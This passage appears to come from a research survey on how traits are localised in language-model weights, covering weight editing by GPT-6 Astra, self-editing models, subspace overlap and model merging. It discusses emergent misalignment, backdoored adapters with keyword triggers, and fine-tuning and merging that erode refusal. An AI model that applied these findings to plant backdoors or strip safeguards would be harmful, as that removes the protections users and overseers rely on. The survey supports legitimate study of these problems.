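SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the layer's weights. For a layer with a ratio of 5, for example, the dose would have to stay well below 0.2. The limit is tightest where the ratio is highest, which fits the idea that a dominant direction affects much more than sycophancy. Edits are therefore specific to sycophancy only when they are small, though one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

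The same ratio identifies the layer to edit before any behavioural test. It also sorts models into three classes, which Noël calls localised, weakly localised and distributed, and the class predicts whether editing one layer will work. The eleventh model does not fit the single-matrix pattern, as one would expect of a model in the distributed class, so a method developed on one model can fail on another even for the same trait.

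Compressing a random direction in the same matrix would be a poor control for the size of this edit. The dominant direction is the one along which the matrix acts most strongly, so compressing a random direction by the same percentage changes the weights less. A fairer comparison would change other weights by the same total amount, or compress the dominant direction of another layer.

Hase and colleagues also raised the problem that a good place to control a trait may not be where the trait originates. Changing one matrix might turn sycophancy up and down even if the decision to agree with the user begins in earlier layers and merely passes through that matrix.

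### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

In November 2026, an AI model made an even smaller edit relative to the size of the network. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 131,072 of the small model's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the share of runs that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

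*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing productive reasoning with a looping version of it. It ran the small model on all eight texts and averaged the residual stream separately over the looping and productive ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.

Astra then changed the output matrices of the feed-forward parts in layers 15 and 19. Each matrix has 3,584 columns, and what the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream is a weighted sum of them. The quantity u·w is how far a column w points along the loop direction, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it:

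w → w − α(u·w)u

At α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. Astra's final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. Astra chose the columns and α by trying various edits on practice problems.

| What Astra changed in layers 15 and 19 | Value of α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | about 9% |
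| All columns | 1 | 33% |
| All columns | 2 | 43% |
| All columns | 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer | 6 | 55% |
| A random direction instead of u | not stated | 12.5% |

The random direction did little, so the choice of u matters. The table has no row for 64 randomly chosen columns, so it is less clear how much the choice of columns matters. Barry replaced Astra's trial and error with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u while barely affecting productive ones. Changing only eight columns per layer, an eighth as many weights, gave 51.7% accuracy on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. So 131,072 is the size of one edit that works, not a measure of how much of the network is involved in looping.

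Setting α to 1 removes everything that the two matrices write along the loop direction, u. If the loops came from there, removal should have been enough, but accuracy kept rising as α increased beyond 1. At α = 6, a column that used to write an amount a along u writes −5a instead. The edit therefore does more than remove a cause in layers 15 and 19, because it makes those layers counteract the loops wherever they originate.

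Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, make this precise. Astra's change to each matrix has the form uvᵀ, where v holds one number per column. For an input h,

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

The edited matrix produces its original output plus an amount of u that depends on the input, so the edit is activation steering with a strength that varies with the context. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets the strength while keeping the direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real responses. Barry saw a smaller difference, with a direction taken from real responses scoring 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points below Astra's direction.

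Recordings of the edited columns' activity fit the steering account. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows that the push is two to four times as large inside loops as in the rest of the same response. The push also makes loops less certain to continue. Given the original model's loops, the edited model assigned a probability below 90% to 15.9% of the tokens, compared with 0.4% for the original model. These figures come from four loops and one control response.

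The edit also improved performance on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and instruction following on IFEval rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. These gains don't show that the edit lacks specificity, because a model that loops on every task will improve on every task when it stops. The edit changed a trait, looping, and the model seems to have had the capabilities already. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent test found that the unedited model scores 44–52% on MATH-500 with its thinking mode switched off. Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7% when Astra tried to improve it.

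### The objections to the Astra result

Takehi and colleagues present the edit as evidence that language models can read and write weights natively. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls this misleading because the work combines two abilities. In some experiments, Astra saw only raw numbers and had no tools, but those networks had at most 172,000 weights. For the Qwen edit, it could write Python and run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts. Honnibal thinks the Qwen edit shows that Astra can do what a human engineer would do, which is useful but does not imply that it understands a language model by looking at its weights.

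Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, examines the edit and finds nothing that a competent researcher wouldn't have tried. The edit uses an established method, which is to collect texts with and without a behaviour, take the difference in internal states, and trim the weights that contribute to that difference. Goedecke makes one error that doesn't affect the argument, which is to say that the loops start after 32,000 tokens. That is the limit at which the test cut off responses that were already looping.

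Takehi and colleagues don't seem to have answered either critic. They did release complete logs of every experiment, as Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming*, and Barry used those logs to reconstruct the search. On Hacker News, one reader complained that Goedecke wasn't impressed enough. The response was that the result is very impressive but not surprising, given what current models can already do in mathematics.

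The criticism about method matters more than the one about novelty for the question of where traits sit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength. Such a search selects whatever raises the score, so the columns it picks need not be the part of the network that causes the loops.

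Honnibal notes that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two 270-million-weight Gemma models was sycophantic, but got it right three times out of three after seeing their attention patterns on sample texts. This doesn't contradict Noël, whose method finds a layer to edit in a model and does not have to decide which of two models has the trait.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, ran a similar test with LoRA adapters. They trained four persona adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two harmless (one explains things as if to a child) and two malicious (one always lies). Astra was given the numbers for one adapter of each kind, with no way to run code, and picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, better than guessing. It never identified what the malicious adapters did. It often reasoned from where the changes were largest,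 for instance that harmless adapters tended to change the later attention layers most. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor triggered only by a certain keyword, Astra did no better than chance.

The location of a weight change may help distinguish two adapters without revealing the behaviour they produce. Running the model gives far more information.

### Models that edit their own weights

Later in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had models of the Qwen3.5 family edit their own weights. Each model could read and change its weights in Python, look at its internal states and run itself on practice problems up to 20 times, but it could not compute gradients or train. The setup included a function that computes W − αuuᵀW, which applies Astra's operation to every column of a matrix at once.

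The 27-billion-weight model's best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit came from the last of eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems before submission. One other session produced a significant gain, and in five the model withdrew its edit. Again, the failure that the best edit corrected involved running out of tokens. In one example, the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times.

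Smaller models in the family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion model withdrew edits that had reduced its accuracy to zero in its own tests. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%. Weights that stop a model from working are far easier to find than weights that control one behaviour. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can program with weights, likewise reports that these models can't yet patch large language models without serious collateral damage.

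In the most instructive experiment on localisation, Fan and colleagues chose the location themselves. They copied the 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the matrix's entries. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The intact model then had to repair the copy, given only the damaged weights and told only that some values were corrupt.

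The repair procedure found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into the rows. Accuracy on mathematics problems recovered from 0% to 33%. The procedure used only mathematics problems written as text, yet the repaired copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on six sets of image questions. On ScreenSpot-v2, a test of locating where to click on a screen, its score rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model.

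The damage alone doesn't show that the eight rows hold the model's mathematics, its understanding of images and its ability to use a screen. Each row of that matrix feeds one coordinate of the residual stream, so filling eight rows with huge random numbers removes information and also sends nonsense to every later layer. The values that restored the abilities were also new, written without access to the originals. When corrupting a set of weights removes a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on those weights only in that they must not interfere with it. To show that the weights produce the behaviour, one would have to replace them with something neutral, such as their values from before fine-tuning, and see whether the behaviour still disappears.

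## Whether different traits use separate directions in weight space

A trait can involve every layer of a network and still be separable from other traits if the weight change that produces it has its own direction. Subtracting that direction would remove the trait without affecting the rest of the model. Researchers test for this by comparing the weight differences from two fine-tuning runs. The results can mislead, because two weight differences can be nearly at right angles and still interfere, or overlap heavily even though the training data had little in common.

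### Measuring the overlap between two weight differences

The simplest measure is cosine similarity:

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = Δ₁·Δ₂ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector Δ. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the earlier four-weight example, Δ₁ was (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0) and Δ₂ was (0.2, 0.6, 0, −0.1). Their dot product is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04 and their lengths are 0.46 and 0.64, which gives a cosine of −0.14. The vectors are close to orthogonal even though both runs changed weights 1 and 2. Both runs increased weight 1 but moved weight 2 in opposite directions, so the contributions of these weights to the dot product nearly cancel.

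A cosine near zero is also what chance would give. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 with n entries each is typically about 1/√n in size. Rotating both vectors until the first lies along an axis doesn't change their cosine, which then equals one entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has a size of about 1/√n. With four weights, this is 0.5, so a cosine of −0.14 is well within the range expected by chance. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002, so even a cosine as small as 0.05 is about 200 times what chance typically gives.

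This baseline assumes that training could have moved the weights in any direction, which isn't true of LoRA. If two LoRA runs start from the same random matrix A and barely alter it, both weight changes respond to the same few input directions. At rank 8 and width 4,096, the typical cosine between otherwise unrelated changes is then 1/√(4,096 × 8), or 0.0055, about 23 times the baseline.

The other common measure compares only the strongest directions of each weight difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) claims that these encode the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. Researchers take the singular value decomposition of each weight difference and keep the output directions u with the largest σ. They find the principal angles between the subspaces that these directions span in two runs. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any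 direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on.

If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions kept from each run, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of S = Q₁ᵀQ₂. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, average the squares of these cosines:

overlap = ‖S‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

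where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

For example, suppose one run's leading directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The two planes share a line, so the first principal angle is 0°. The second has a cosine of 0.6, so it is about 53°. The overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, which is close to the average of 0.67 for two random planes in three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the average would be 0.0005, so an overlap of 0.68 would be very strong evidence of shared structure.

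Subspace overlap doesn't depend on the sign of a change. A weight difference and its negative have a cosine similarity of −1 but an overlap of 1, even though one may add a trait and the other remove it. When researchers compare only output directions, the overlap also doesn't depend on which inputs trigger the change.

### Orthogonal changes that still interfere

Suppose two runs change the same matrix by Δ₁ = uv₁ᵀ and Δ₂ = uv₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal. The cosine between the changes is zero, but the overlap between their output directions is 1. For an input h, the first change adds (v₁·h)u to the output and the second adds (v₂·h)u. The changes have identical effects if every real input contains v₁ and v₂ in equal amounts, but they never act on the same input if no input contains both. The weights are the same in either case, so we can't determine from them alone whether the changes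 interfere.

One can include the inputs by averaging the product of the two effects over a task:

average of (Δ₁h)·(Δ₂h) = tr(Δ₁ΣΔ₂ᵀ)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ and tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is proportional to the ordinary dot product of the weights for every pair of changes only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches the same condition from an analysis of forgetting. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) makes a related argument, that a weight difference mixes several capabilities whose effects on behaviour are not orthogonal, so making the weight differences orthogonal is not enough.

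Merging can disrupt a trait even when the models' weight differences are nearly orthogonal. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the weight differences of reasoning models with those of instruction-tuned models. The similarity between the leading subspaces was below 0.1 in every layer and type of matrix, which they take as a sign of little interference. They then used task arithmetic to merge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. The average mathematics score only fell from 64.8 to 64.2, but on IFEval, 6.4% of the merged model's responses lacked the token that closes its reasoning. Low subspace similarity was thus a fair guide to whether the merge would preserve a capability, but a poor one for a trait that depends on one or two tokens.

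Huang and colleagues fixed the format by controlling how the merged weights respond to particular inputs. Using 150 reasoning examples, they recorded the internal inputs h that each matrix receives at the special thinking tokens. They then removed the part of the instruction-tuning difference that responds to those inputs, so that the remaining difference Δ satisfies Δh = 0. At those positions, each matrix should give nearly the same output as before the merge. With this step and a second one that strengthens attention to the instructions, every response included the closing token. The merged model scored 63.2 on IFEval, compared with 60.4 for task arithmetic and 55.5 for the original reasoning model.

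The directions may be less separate than a similarity just under 0.1 suggests, because that value could still be well above chance for a few leading directions among thousands. The seven-billion-weight models also didn't start from exactly the same weights. DeepSeek trained its model from a version of Qwen2.5 that already had extra mathematical training, so the angle at that size may partly reflect mathematics rather than reasoning.

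Some abilities may have no direction of their own. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied activation oracles, which are LoRA adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal states. One adapter had learned to classify internal states and another to answer questions about system prompts. The cosine similarity between the two adapters was 0.08 on Qwen3-8B and 0.04 on Gemma 2 9B. The test was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task neither adapter had trained for.

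On Qwen3-8B, neither adapter found the secret word in more than 9.5% of cases, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. An adapter trained on both kinds of data reached 23.7%. The best weighted sum of the separate adapters reproduced only 37% of the squared length of this joint adapter's weight difference. The missing part found no secret words alone, but adding it to the weighted sum restored the full 23.7%. Because the missing part helps only in combination with the weighted sum, it should not be called the direction for finding secret words.

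### One trait from many datasets

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because quite different training data lead to what looks like the same trait. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that they praised dictators and recommended crimes. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented the effect, so the code can't be the whole cause. Turner and colleagues later produced the trait with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice about extreme sports.

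Nadaf compared how Turner and colleagues' three adapters shift the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On an index where 1 means the same direction, they scored 0.90, about eight times the 0.11 that matched random adapters scored in the same analysis. This is good evidence that the three adapters push the model's internal states in a shared direction. The ratio would be 64 against the chance value of 0.014 (1/√n for the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream), but that baseline is too low because the analysis leaves some correlation even between unrelated adapters.

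Evidence from internal states is weaker evidence about the weights, because different weight changes can have the same effect on internal states. Nadaf used a simple method to translate the direction in internal states into a component of the weights. This component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and removing it had no more effect than removing a random component of the same size. The weight changes did concentrate, roughly a hundredfold, in another shared subspace with eight dimensions. But Nadaf built that subspace from the adapters' own weight changes, so some concentration was guaranteed.

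Mixing the adapters is a more direct test of whether they work together. Zhou and Rodolà mixed the medical adapter with the financial one, and separately with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. They measured broad misalignment on general questions, counting only coherent answers. The table gives each mixture's misalignment rate as a percentage of the rate expected if mixing lost none of the misalignment. The expected rate is the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates when both are misaligned, and the misaligned adapter's original rate when the other is harmless.

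| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless partner | 77% | 19% | 1% |

Half of one misaligned adapter produces almost no misalignment, but half of one plus half of another produces nearly the full amount, so the two halves must reinforce each other.

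The effects of two adapters can add up even if the adapters don't share a direction in the weights. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and each full adapter raises them by 7, to −1, or a rate of 27%. Half of one adapter raises them to −4.5, or 1.1%, and half of each raises them to −1, or 27% again. This arithmetic is the same whether the adapters are identical or orthogonal, as long as both raise the log-odds of the same answers. The mixtures show that the two adapters have compatible effects. To show that they also share a direction in the weights, one would have to measure the angle between them and compare it with a suitable baseline.

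### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice teaches it to give such advice and also makes it broadly misaligned. These two effects could sit in different parts of the weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found signs of this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In their set of rank-1 adapters, some carried general misalignment, while others carried misalignment only in the domain of the training data.

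Evidence from individual weights supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that contribute to misaligned answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights to zero before fine-tuning the model on bad advice. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, zeroing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. Zeroing random weights had no such effect.

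Nadaf got a different result by blocking a subspace of the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The method may not be precise enough to separate the two. The measurement may also be part of the reason, because Nadaf used the same alignment scores to measure the narrow behaviour, and anything that raises those scores everywhere will make that behaviour seem to disappear.

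Even the general part of misalignment may depend on the task a request sets. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a training set for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned a model on each of the twelve sets and tested every model on all twelve combinations. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to requests that set the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring in one topic was much more misaligned when tutoring in other topics than a model trained on bad critiques was.

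Misalignment rates vary between tasks partly because some prompts leave more room for a coherent but harmful answer. An open question about money leaves more room than a request to summarise a passage, and Askin and colleagues found higher misalignment rates on prompts with more room. If this were the only cause, the same tasks would produce the most misalignment in every model, whatever it had trained on. A single direction that differed only in strength between models would tend to produce the same pattern. But models show extra misalignment on the task they trained on, which suggests that each training run also produces changes specific to its task.

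They confirmed the pattern in a small model trained on artificial data, where they could set how similar two tasks or topics were. Misalignment remained substantial when only the topic changed, but it fell sharply when the task changed, even when the topics were similar.

Repairing the models was much less specific. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero. If bad tutoring and bad critique used completely separate directions, good examples of one should not have repaired the other so well. The most natural reading is that the tasks share a large component and each has a smaller one of its own. This is an inference from behaviour, because the experiments did not compare directions in the weights.

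Most of these results also come from LoRA, which may have affected them. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. LoRA moved the model's internal states towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. A shared direction found in LoRA adapters might therefore partly result from LoRA itself, because it restricts each weight change to a few directions.

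### The search for a safety subspace

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this behaviour. If the behaviour had its own small subspace, developers could protect it by keeping later weight changes out of that subspace. In a promising early result, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that safety behaviour depended on a region containing less than 3% of the weights.

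*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on a sensitive subspace, the d directions in which a small change to the weights most alters the model's safe responses. A random change to n weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into that subspace. With 100 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million, so unrelated fine-tuning ought to be harmless.

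They argue that fine-tuning can still cause damage when its first step is orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, because the curvature of the training loss can bend later steps into it. Under their assumptions, the distance travelled inside the subspace grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Their assumptions include that there are few sensitive directions and that the starting model is perfectly aligned.

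Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each model, they computed the weight difference between the base version and the developer's aligned version, and took its leading directions as the candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate by tuning the base model only on safe responses. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful exchanges, and checked how the new weight differences related to each candidate.

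The leading directions contained no more of the harmful weight difference than of the mathematical one, whereas a real safety subspace should contain more. The share of each difference that fell inside them rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, as it did for random subspaces. The part inside the leading directions tended to affect behaviour more than a random part with the same share. But this was true of mathematics as well as harmfulness, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions are important for learning in general.

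The extra effect was small in some cases. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B had a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90, between its controls' 1.92 and 1.83. Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Removing the part of the weight difference inside the candidate subspace lowered mathematical ability and harmfulness together.

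They also compared the subspaces of the weight differences directly. If alignment training and harmful fine-tuning shared a safety subspace, they should have overlapped most, because they affect safety in opposite ways and the overlap measure ignores sign. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful fine-tuning.

The training setup may explain this result. Both runs started from the same aligned model and followed the same team's procedure, while the developers' alignment training was separate and probably much larger. This explanation works less well for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues tuned for safety themselves. In those models, the safety difference overlapped more with mathematics than with harmful fine-tuning, even though the safe and harmful examples came from the same dataset.

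The measure also compares only the output directions of each matrix. A model could use the same output directions to solve equations and to refuse requests, with different inputs triggering each behaviour. Two functions can therefore be separate even if they share output directions, just as orthogonal weight differences can still interfere.

This work shows fairly convincingly that the leading directions of an alignment update are not specific to safety. Springer and colleagues define their subspace by how sensitive safety is to changes in the weights, which may have little to do with where alignment training moved the weights. But they would still have to show that their directions are specific to safety, because a direction to which every behaviour is sensitive would also fit their definition.

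Orgad and colleagues report that setting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to zero sharply reduced harmful responses, even under techniques designed to bypass refusal. In an eight-billion-weight model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. They scored each weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful responses and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech.

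The experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues are too narrow to support the broad claim that safety has no separate subspace. They searched among the leading directions of a few weight differences. A fixed set of weights is also a linear subspace, with one axis for each weight, and a small set could easily contribute too little to those directions to be noticed.

The method excludes weights that matter for ordinary tasks, so it is likely to find a set that looks separate, but it failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities. Neither the next-ranked weights nor random weights of matching size reproduced the effect on harmful responses. The separation was incomplete, because the altered models followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless requests for financial advice. The experiment shows only that the weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient, since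 a model that kept only those weights would not work at all.

Setting the weights behind harmful responses to zero did not prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice, so these two unsafe traits seem to depend on at least partly different weights.

The model's training also affects how separable harmful responses are. Aligned models showed a much clearer separation than their pretrained versions. Across OLMo 3 checkpoints, a separation beyond refusal appeared only once the developers began training the model to prefer aligned responses. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of more training. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning without explicit alignment training, showed no such separation.

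## Which traits survive when models are merged

Merging models is a behavioural test of whether their traits are separable in the weights. Suppose one model has trait A, another has trait B, and each trait depends on its own part of the weight change. A model that combines the two changes should show both traits. The test detects any interference that affects behaviour, and it doesn't require measuring angles or subspaces.

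However, an equal mixture is θ₀ + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B, so trait A may disappear because half of Δ_A is too little to produce it, whatever Δ_B does. Testing θ₀ + ½Δ_A alone would show whether halving Δ_A is enough to remove the trait. Adding both changes in full, θ₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B, would avoid the halving. Few experiments include either control, so a trait that disappears when models are merged may still be separable.

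### Three kinds of interference

Two changes to a model's weights interfere when combining them weakens or distorts the effect each has alone. This can happen in a model with only two weights. The first weight turns an input x into an internal value w₁x, and the second turns that value into the output w₂w₁x. Both weights start at 1, and the table gives the outputs for x = 1.

| Kind of interference | Model A (w₁, w₂) | Model B (w₁, w₂) | Average | Outputs of A, B and the average |
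|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed signs | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 3, −1, 1 |
| Diluted magnitudes | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3, 1, 2 |
| Mismatched activations | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) | 4, 4, 6.25 |

Suppose a trait appears when the output exceeds 2.5. In the first row, model A raised w₂ by 2 and model B lowered it by 2, so averaging them restores the starting model and removes the trait. In the second row, model B left w₂ unchanged, but averaging still halves A's change and the output falls below 2.5.

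In the third row, the two changes are orthogonal and both models output 4, yet the model with their averaged weights outputs 6.25. Model B learned its large w₂ alongside an internal value of 1, but that value is 2.5 in the merged model. TIES's vote on signs can reduce the first two problems but not the third, because TIES doesn't use the activations, the values that pass through the network.

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that whether a merge fails depends on which tasks are combined, not on the merging method, and traces the failures to incompatible hidden states. If two models' hidden states for the same input are a distance D apart, any merged state must be at least D/2 from one of them. The paper proves a similar bound for models with no loss barrier between them, so low loss along the path between two models doesn't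 rule out incompatible hidden states. But a distant hidden state only affects the merged model's output if later layers respond to the difference.

### Refusal against harm grading

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested two safety behaviours that would be useful in the same model. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google model with about a billion weights, to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale. They fine-tuned a second copy to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They then merged the two copies in equal shares.

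| Model | Grading accuracy | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survives merging better than grading does under every method. The linear average keeps 88% of the refusal gain over the original model and 16% of the grading gain.

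The two weight differences had a cosine of only 0.011, so they did not broadly oppose each other. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to their difference in size. The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its weight difference was four to five times as large in every layer. Where the two models' weight changes had opposite signs, the refusing model's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time, which explains the TIES results well.

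The size of the weight changes explains the linear average less well. Averaging halves both changes regardless of size, and the grading model's small change was enough on its own to raise accuracy from 0.3% to 77.0%. Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, to match the grading model. If size were the cause, grading should have recovered in the linear average, but its accuracy fell slightly, to 10.5%. Only DARE with TIES reversed the pattern, scoring 20.0% on grading and 29.2% on refusal. That refusal rate nearly matches the original model's, so this merger lost almost everything the refusal training had added. Choudhary and colleagues still interpret the rerun as supporting their account, but note that the retrained model was also a weaker refuser.

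The grading score probably measures the form of the response as well as recognition of harm. Guessing among four grades would give about 25% if the grades were equally common, so the original model's 0.3% suggests that it rarely gave a usable grade. The merged models may have the same problem. The grading model hardly ever refused an attack, presumably because it responded with a grade. A grade and a refusal would both occupy the first few tokens of a response, so a merged model may be unable to show both traits even if it has learned both.

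The merged models can evidently still recognise a good deal of harm, since the linear average refused 81% of attacks and answered 81% of harmless requests. But it lost the tendency to report a grade, and perhaps the ability to make finer distinctions between levels.

Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that each model needs. The grading model needed 76 of its 104 heads, the refusing model needed 63, and 46 heads were in both sets. Two random sets of those sizes would also share 46 heads on average, so the overlap isn't evidence that the models share mechanisms. The search also seems unstable. The linear and SLERP merges have nearly identical weights and scores, but of the heads that only the grading model needed, 43% were still necessary in one merge and 67% in the other.

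A test of one small model and one pair of traits can't establish that refusal generally prevails over other traits. But the result agrees with the RAIN-Merging experiment, where a trait also weakened even though the weight differences were nearly orthogonal.

### Reasoning models and outlier activations

Mismatched activations may matter more when the endpoints process the same input very differently. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied merges of reasoning models with ordinary ones, focusing on outliers, defined as activations more than five times the mean. The reasoning model produced larger outliers than the ordinary model for the same input. In a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, outliers were most common in the first and last layers. Reducing the reasoning model's share in outlier-rich layers lowered accuracy much faster than reducing it elsewhere.

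Their method, ORCA, first shrinks the reasoning model's matrices in each layer by dividing them by

s = √(largest weight in the reasoning model / largest weight in the base model)

with both weights taken as absolute values. If the reasoning model's largest weight is 1.21 times the other's, s is 1.1. ORCA then gives layers with more outliers a larger share of the reasoning model, and adjusts some of these shares for each input.

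The evidence for the outlier rule is fairly weak. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 53.6% with equal shares in every layer, 54.9% with shares allocated by outliers, and 52.7% with shares allocated at random. It was 45.6% when shares rose steadily with depth and 47.2% when they fell steadily. The full method averaged 57.4%, compared with 54.9% for AIM, an existing merging method that it builds on. Almost all of that difference comes from AIME24, where accuracy rose from 20.0% to 33.3%, a difference of four problems out of 30.

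The ordinary mergers in the same experiment are more informative about separability. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Model | Accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 1,404 |
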